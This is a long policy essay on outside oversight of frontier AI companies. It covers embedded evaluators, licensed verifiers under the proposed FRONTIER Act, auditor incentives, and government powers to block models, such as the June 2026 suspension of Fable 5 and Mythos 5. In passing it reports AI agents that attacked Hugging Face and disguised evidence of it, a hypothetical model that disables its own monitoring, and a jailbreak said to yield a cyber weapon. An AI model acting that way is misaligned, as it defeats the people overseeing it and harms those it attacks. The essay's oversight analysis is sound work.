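The six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic describes the outside review as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes it as independent assessments of its safety controls.

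On either description, a company could keep the pledge with a much smaller programme than Anthropic's. It could hire an accounting firm to spend two weeks checking that its safety procedures exist, without letting anyone test an unreleased model or interview an engineer. No court can enforce the pledge, but it gives journalists and legislators a reason to ask all six companies who their outside auditor is and what that auditor has seen.

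### Comparing evaluators with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so examiners work on the premises to catch dangerous bets early.

The biggest difference between bank examiners and an evaluator like METR is legal power. In the United States, examiners of national banks have a statutory right to look into all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. The agencies that employ examiners can subpoena records, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its managers. METR can ask Anthropic for a document and complain publicly if it doesn't get one, but no law obliges Anthropic to hand over the document or to let METR stay.

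Bank examiners had legal power before the 2008 financial crisis but were still ineffective. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and seeking consensus watered down their findings. One person told Beim that he had seen regulatory capture set in within his first three weeks on the job.

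Beim's findings are worrying for embedded evaluators because the examiners he described had public salaries and a legal right to be in the building, while METR's staff need Anthropic's goodwill to keep working in its offices. Some of METR's staff also have friends at AI companies. Sharing offices and lunches with the people they assess could make evaluators reluctant to be blunt, even if nobody threatens their access. Rotating them between companies would weaken those ties but increase the risk of leaks, which Anthropic cites as its reason for withholding model designs.

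Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, but outsiders can read METR's conclusions and look for signs of deference. So far there are few. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey behind it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But both reviews came from short or recent engagements, and deference would probably grow over years of working together.

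### When the evaluator and the company disagree

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model, already in use inside the company, sometimes disables its own monitoring. The evaluator considers this a grave danger. The company's researchers think the test was unrealistic and want to keep using the model.

At Anthropic, METR would presumably raise the problem with staff first and then write a report. Anthropic could remove material in the agreed categories, which might include an architectural detail that explains the behaviour. It could not veto METR's conclusion that the model was dangerous, and METR could object publicly to the redactions. Customers, legislators and California's Attorney General would then know there was a serious dispute. Anthropic could keep using the model throughout, and could also release it.

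If SecureBio found a comparable danger in its biological work, the public might hear nothing, because a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

At OpenAI, the outcome would depend on who found the problem. If Transluce found it, Transluce could not publish the result while the model remained internal, but its complete, unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI refused more access or demanded unreasonable redactions, Transluce could also complain to the company's executives and then to the committee. Transluce might be free to publish if OpenAI later released the model, but that would be too late for an early warning.

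Apollo's terms look better for the public because it plans to report on internal use, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is embarrassing. But if the best evidence came from an engineer's account of a failure, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest to that account, or independent proof, before publishing it. METR might also find the failure if it occurred in the training run METR is examining, and could then investigate further within that run. Goodfire would report the failure to OpenAI's researchers, who could repair the model if they agreed it was faulty.

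The committee is the only body in these arrangements with a power resembling a veto, because commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025 let the committee halt a model's release. That power would not clearly stop staff from using a model internally before release. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so they are independent of the company's managers but still part of the wider organisation. The public has a better chance of learning about the dispute under Anthropic's arrangement, while OpenAI's gives the full evidence to people who might be able to act on it.

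Neither arrangement lets the evaluator order a pause while the argument continues, and that can take a long time. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared in early November, nearly four months later. The delay did little harm in that case, where both sides thought the immediate risk was low. But an attack can happen much faster than a review, and OpenAI's agents took only about two and a half days to attack Hugging Face.

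## Licensed private verification organisations

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators themselves, and no law stops either company from dismissing them. A government could instead require each leading developer to hire a government-licensed outside assessor. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve that outcome. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed organisation, and the government withdraws the licence of any organisation whose clients fail to achieve the outcome.

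Licensed private verification differs from METR's work at Anthropic because Anthropic volunteered for that work and METR answers to no licensing authority. It also differs from agency inspection, which public employees carry out using the government's methods. Advocates of regulatory markets hope to keep the legal force of inspection without the limits on public pay and hiring. Private verifiers can offer high salaries, and officials need to supervise only a few verifiers instead of examining every model. Sceptics include Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews.

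The system also needs officials who can tell whether a verifier has failed, which is hard when the verifier's job is to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a good verifier's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad verifier's client has a 3% chance. After five years, the chance of a clean record is 95% for the good verifier and 86% for the bad one. Officials would learn very little by waiting for results, so they have to judge verifiers by their methods and by which near misses those verifiers catch or overlook.

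### Who must hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It calls the verifiers independent verification organisations and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending are totals over the previous 36 months.

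| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
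| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a start-up could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the top tier because it has nothing to sell yet. He would put a company in the top tier if it met either threshold. He also objects that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

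The annual auditor and the verifier can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a framework lets a developer run hacking tests without monitoring its agents' reasoning. The auditor would find that the developer had followed its framework, while the verifier could find the framework itself dangerous.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

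### The standard and the six-monthly report

A verifier has to decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks is an odd standard for a safety assessor. If two models are equally likely to help someone start a pandemic, the one expected to lead to more new medicines is more likely to pass. The verifier must forecast both the medicines and the risk of a pandemic, and the developer, which knows the product best, has reason to be optimistic about the medicines. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to apply, although it might block a model whose benefits were enormous.

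At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress its findings. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new evidence undermines an earlier conclusion, the verifier must send a further report within a week.

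Verifiers would have a legal right to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need, including for models used only inside the company. This would give them much more access than Apollo Research has at OpenAI, where it can speak freely only with approved staff. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, which is small for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

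The verifier has much less power over what happens next. The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond to a report, but doesn't list refusing to carry out a recommendation as a violation. Regulations could add a duty to fix some problems. Without such a duty, a developer could answer every report on time, accept a poor verdict and carry on. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has campaigned for this model of verification, wants the government to be able to act on such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

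### Emergency orders

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

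These powers would provide the authority that METR lacks at Anthropic, but a political appointee would hold them rather than the verifier. The appointee could also act without a verifier's warning. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Who licenses the verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods.

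A verifier also loses its licence if a model it has approved turns out not to meet the standard, unless it can show that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems, but they might report too many. A cautious verifier might list two hundred weaknesses to protect itself, and officials could miss the few that matter.

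The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary, including what they must disclose about their funding. For the simpler annual audits, the bill itself prohibits the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. For the more important assessments, the bill sets no limit on how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer, and each developer picks its own verifier.

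Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, a non-profit with fifty staff could probably never insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But near-total immunity removes one of the main reasons an ordinary auditor has to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as verifiers' main incentive.

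That threat depends on an office that the bill barely establishes. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of the definitions. The office gets no authorised budget and no special power to hire experts, but must write the main rules within 180 days. An earlier draft gave these duties to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year. After CAISI's troubles in 2026, a new office might have a cleaner start, but it would begin with no staff.

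### State laws and the November rewrite

The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it debatable whether the clause covers laws already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at frontier laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently meant to include existing laws.

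The timing could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The bill sets no delay before overriding state law, but very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the first licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, that would be about a year and a half after the bill became law. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, the auditing institute AVERI calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to remain until their replacements are ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI also objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

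The sponsors had already compromised once by narrowing their June draft, which would have overridden state laws on model development much more broadly. King reports that more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against that draft. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the narrower bill.

By then the partnership was in doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January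 2027, so she may no longer need many Republican votes in the House. She would still need some in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president could veto the bill.

### What the states have tried

State proposals differ mainly in whether developers must use a verifier. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, made certification voluntary. The state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers that chose to be certified would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That defence could encourage developers to seek certification, but a lenient certificate would provide the same defence as a rigorous one, and people injured by leniently certified systems would find it harder to win compensation.

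AB 1405, another California proposal from 2025, would regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and the public could report them for misconduct. The bill would not itself require developers to commission audits, so its effect would depend on other laws.

In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent outside audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. California's legislators had removed such a requirement from SB 53. Requiring an audit is a smaller step than creating a regulatory market, in which the government also licenses the assessors and can put bad ones out of business.

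### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Any of these laws would need a shared definition of a thorough audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to provide one in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions, because a good result on one finished model can hide a badly run organisation. They also say auditors should be able to interview staff and see the models' inner workings, training processes, allocation of computing power and governance records.

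Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's access at Anthropic, which began nine months later, probably meets much of this standard.

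At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Even the fourth might not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, where the agents rather than the company had disguised some of the evidence.

Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would carry out the audits. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw accreditation. This body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee accounting firms after Enron collapsed. The FRONTIER Act instead puts licensing inside the Commerce Department, where a change of administration could quickly change how strictly officials enforce the licensing rules.

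Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire when a company changes the model or the conditions on which the audit's conclusion depended. This would usefully supplement six-monthly reports, since a developer can release several models between reports. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom. They know the subject well, but their organisations would gain from a large market for audits.

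### Five clients and a handful of verifiers

King expects competition to improve verifiers, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also prefer a verifier that asks fewer questions, and an easy assessment is usually faster and cheaper too. Licensing is supposed to stop verifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

With only about five very large developers, a verifier would depend heavily on each client's fees. Accountants often deal with this problem by limiting how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and their international ethics code treats a share above 15% from a listed company as a threat to independence. Verifiers couldn't meet that limit with these clients alone, because even a firm with equal fees from all five would get 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying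 equal fees to stay below 15%.

A strict income limit would therefore favour large consultancies such as Accenture, despite their other commercial ties to developers. A specialised non-profit has no consulting business to protect, but losing one client could force it to lay off half its staff.

Verifiers may become concentrated for the same reasons developers have. Each needs rare experts and secure premises before it can take its first client, and it can cover these fixed costs more easily with several clients. If there are only three verifiers, revoking one's licence could leave two developers without an assessor and the remaining verifiers short of staff. Officials would then hesitate to revoke a licence, even though revocation is their strongest power. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Arthur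 Andersen's collapse had already reduced the number of large accounting firms to four, and the government settled with KPMG rather than risk reducing it to three.

The number of licences could also overstate how many independent opinions verifiers provide. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, so three of them might hire the same small team to assess biological risks. Any mistake by that team would appear in all three reports. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, which should at least make such overlaps easier to notice.

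### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Its law required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and randomly placed about half of the factories under new rules for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams did back-checks, repeating the measurements at some factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

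Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, or airborne dust and soot. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings.

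Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so lack of skill can't explain most of the false reports. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

The result suggests that an AI assessor may skew its findings in the client's favour when the client can choose, pay and replace it, even if the law demands honesty. It's much less certain that the same remedy would work as well for AI. A second team can check a chimney reading by taking another one, but there is no comparable measurement of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a routine test that many auditors could perform, while very few people can assess a frontier developer.

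Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked by repeating them. A second team could rerun a test of how often attackers get past a safeguard, or recount the security alerts that staff left unread. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but they would need money and staff to do this regularly.

### What went wrong at the rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies had much more to lose than Gujarat's auditors, and their reputations still didn't keep them honest. Before 2008, banks turned thousands of home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so the banks needed high ratings to sell to them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

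Bad models and unrealistic assumptions about house prices explain part of this failure, but pressure from customers also contributed. The economist Lawrence White argued in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that agencies were under less pressure when they rated ordinary company bonds, because thousands of companies issued them and no single one mattered much to an agency. A few banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, and each could threaten to take a large amount of business elsewhere. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market, because verifiers would also depend on a few large customers.

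Changing who chooses the assessor has also proved hard with the rating agencies. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate such securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into effect.

### When one developer provides most of the income

Suppose a verifier earns $50 million a year, $35 million of it from one developer, and discovers that the developer's monitoring often fails during internal use. If the verifier reports this plainly, there is a 50% chance that the developer will switch to a rival, so an honest report would cost the verifier an expected $17.5 million a year.

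If the verifier plays down the problem, it keeps the client but may lose its licence and all $50 million. Call the chance of that q. Leniency then has an expected cost of $50 million × q, and honesty is the cheaper choice only if q is above 35%. More generally, honesty pays when:

q > p × f

Here p is the chance that the verifier loses this client by reporting honestly, and f is the share of the verifier's income that comes from the client. The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which matter in practice, but it shows the financial incentive that people must resist to follow the rules.

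Suppose officials re-examine one report in five, catch half of the concealed problems in those reports, and revoke the licence whenever they catch one. Then q is 10%. The table compares this with the chance of revocation needed under different rules, using illustrative values of p.

| Rules | p | f | Revocation chance needed | Is 10% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 50% | 70% | 35% | No |
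| Shared fund pays, but developer chooses | 50% | 70% | 35% | No |
| Random assignment, but developer pays | 10% | 70% | 7% | Yes |
| Random assignment, and shared fund pays | 2% | 70% | 1.4% | Yes |

Pooling the fees does little by itself if developers still choose their verifiers, because a verifier loses the income when a client leaves. It does stop the developer from delaying payment or bargaining over the price after a bad report. Randomly assigning verifiers for a fixed term, perhaps three years, matters more, because the developer can't dismiss a verifier for an honest report. With both measures in place, the developer has only indirect means of pressure, such as offering consulting work or jobs. Rules against selling other services to a client would reduce this pressure, as would a waiting period before staff move between a verifier and a developer, which Brundage and colleagues recommend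 in both directions.

If verifiers were assigned at random and there were only a few, a developer would often get the same one again, and might get one without the right expertise. Officials would have to assign only among qualified firms. Random assignment also removes the competition for clients that is supposed to make a regulatory market better than ordinary inspection. Officials could restore some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up when a second team repeats the work.

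## Government power to review or block a model

A verifier would need someone else to stop a dangerous model, even if no developer could dismiss the verifier. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, but Congress has not passed the bill. The Commerce Department nevertheless stopped two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Within hours of the department sending Anthropic a letter, no customer anywhere could use either model.

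### Four different powers

People who call for government review of AI models may have any of four powers in mind:

- **To be notified.** The developer must tell officials that a model exists or that something has gone wrong with it.
- **To test.** Officials can examine the model, and the developer can't refuse them access.
- **To delay.** The developer must wait for a set period before release.
- **To forbid.** The developer can't release the model, or must withdraw it, until officials are satisfied.

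A long enough delay works much like a ban, because a frontier model stays ahead of its rivals for only a few months.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be notified | Some state laws, but no general federal duty | Yes, for the most capable models and serious incidents | No frontier AI law |
| To test | By agreement | Yes, since August 2026 | By agreement |
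| To delay | No general law, but the White House has asked for delays | No waiting period before launch | Persuasion only |
| To forbid | No general law, but Commerce has used export controls | Yes, after a model reaches the market | No frontier AI law |

The American government has little more formal power than the British government, but it has blocked or delayed more models than either of the others. It has done this by using a law written for other purposes and by making requests that companies were reluctant to refuse.

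### The executive order of June 2

Some administration officials had compared their plans for overseeing models to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The president then backed away from the idea. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures.

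The president signed the narrower version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

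Representative Josh Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (*STATEMENT*, Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Hatheway had already objected to an earlier version of the plan, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight and that the companies under review would have helped design the review (*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

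The order mattered less than what officials did without it. The government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before August 1, when the 60 days allowed for its own testing arrangement ended. The order states that nothing in its section on model testing authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But that sentence limits only what the section permits, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws.

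### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the dispute to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Dario Amodei refused.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

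The government mainly feared that China or another adversary would use the models for hacking. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays Sacks's account that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, Anthropic would not fix the flaw or pull the model, and export controls were a last resort.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release any new models. But it said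 officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The public accounts don't show who was right about the jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing it down. Amazon's warning deserves some weight because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so it stood to lose money from a ban. However, Amazon also develops competing models. And if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, removing Fable 5 would have protected very little.

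### An export law applied to a chatbot

Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Commerce can also send one company a letter that makes it apply for a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

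The law's reach depends on what the user receives. Model weights are technology, so sending them abroad fits the rules fairly well. But Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive only answers, not the weights. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, but that would hardly justify banning foreigners from asking harmless questions. Commerce could only defend a ban on all foreign use by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

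Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the ban, and four House members from both parties demanded to know its legal basis.

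### How the ban ended

White House officials initially told WIRED they would let the models return only if Anthropic could guarantee that nobody would bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and Anthropic believed no developer could do it.

After two weeks of talks, the government accepted much less. On June 26, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. On June 30, it removed the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic said it had blocked the particular jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department could reconsider its decision if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

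The change in what officials demanded is good evidence for the criticism that they had no standard. Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. He had a stake in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, though he also called the government's safety concerns legitimate. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, because both Fable 5 and OpenAI's next model reached the public within weeks.

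### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Officials reportedly hoped that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

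OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. That is accurate, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's models offline after the rival turned down a request. Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly, according to The Information. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, DW reports.

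The model went on general release on July 9. A White House official denied having approved it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). This denial makes the power harder to challenge, because a company can appeal against a refused licence, but it is much less clear what a court could overturn when officials have only made a request.

### What concentration contributed

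Soon after Amazon's chief executive warned one cabinet secretary, Anthropic's two best models became unavailable in every country where it sold them. This was possible because Anthropic alone controlled access to them. The Commerce Department's letter would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had published the weights. If thirty companies had sold equally good models, officials would have had to write to each one, and customers could have switched suppliers during the dispute.

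The power to stop a model this quickly is valuable if the model is dangerous, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can be over before a slower regulator acts. But the same speed let officials shut down a product for hundreds of millions of people before anyone had determined whether the evidence was sound, and foreign governments and customers had no say in the decision.

Early access to GPT-5.6 could help a power company on the approved list find holes in its software before attackers did, but it could also help a bank on the list get ahead of banks that weren't. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law or process. Ball fears more broadly that if only a few organisations may use the best models, they will mostly be ones that are already powerful, including the government.

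### The European Commission's powers

Companies do not need the European Commission's permission to launch a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after they learn that it will. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can first demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can open talks with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company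 with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, far above the penalties in California's law.

The EU also has something close to a published standard, a 2025 code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a frontier developer or ordered a recall in the first four months. This is weak evidence about how much the powers matter, because officials can achieve a lot in private talks when both sides know that a fine is possible. The powers also have a geographical limit. If a developer keeps a model off the European market, someone elsewhere could still use it to attack Europeans.

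### The FTC and existing law

A government can also investigate AI companies under existing laws. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. If a developer advertised safeguards that it knew didn't work, for example, the FTC could treat the advertising as deception. The remedies can be severe, as in a 2021 settlement that made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with customers' pictures.

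The advantage of this approach is that it needs no new law from Congress. But the FTC has no power to approve models before release, and consumer law is poorly suited to some dangers. For example, it would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it honestly described a reckless test. The FTC's head is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the inquiry may not be entirely separate from White House policy.

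### Review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 to make government testing mandatory. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the NSA and the Defense Department. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

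The agency would have 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend this once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

This default protects companies from officials who never answer, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the NSA was short of staff. An overworked agency might also recommend sweeping changes on the last day to avoid letting a model through unchecked. The small number of developers makes the deadline more realistic. If five companies each submitted four models a year and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about three under way at a time.

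The NSA has secure premises and hacking expertise, but breaking into foreign computers is part of its job, so it might be tempted to keep quiet about a model's ability that it wanted to use. The bill also largely doesn't cover internal deployment, since its reviews come before release. The NSA would probably never have received the prototype that did most to breach Hugging Face.

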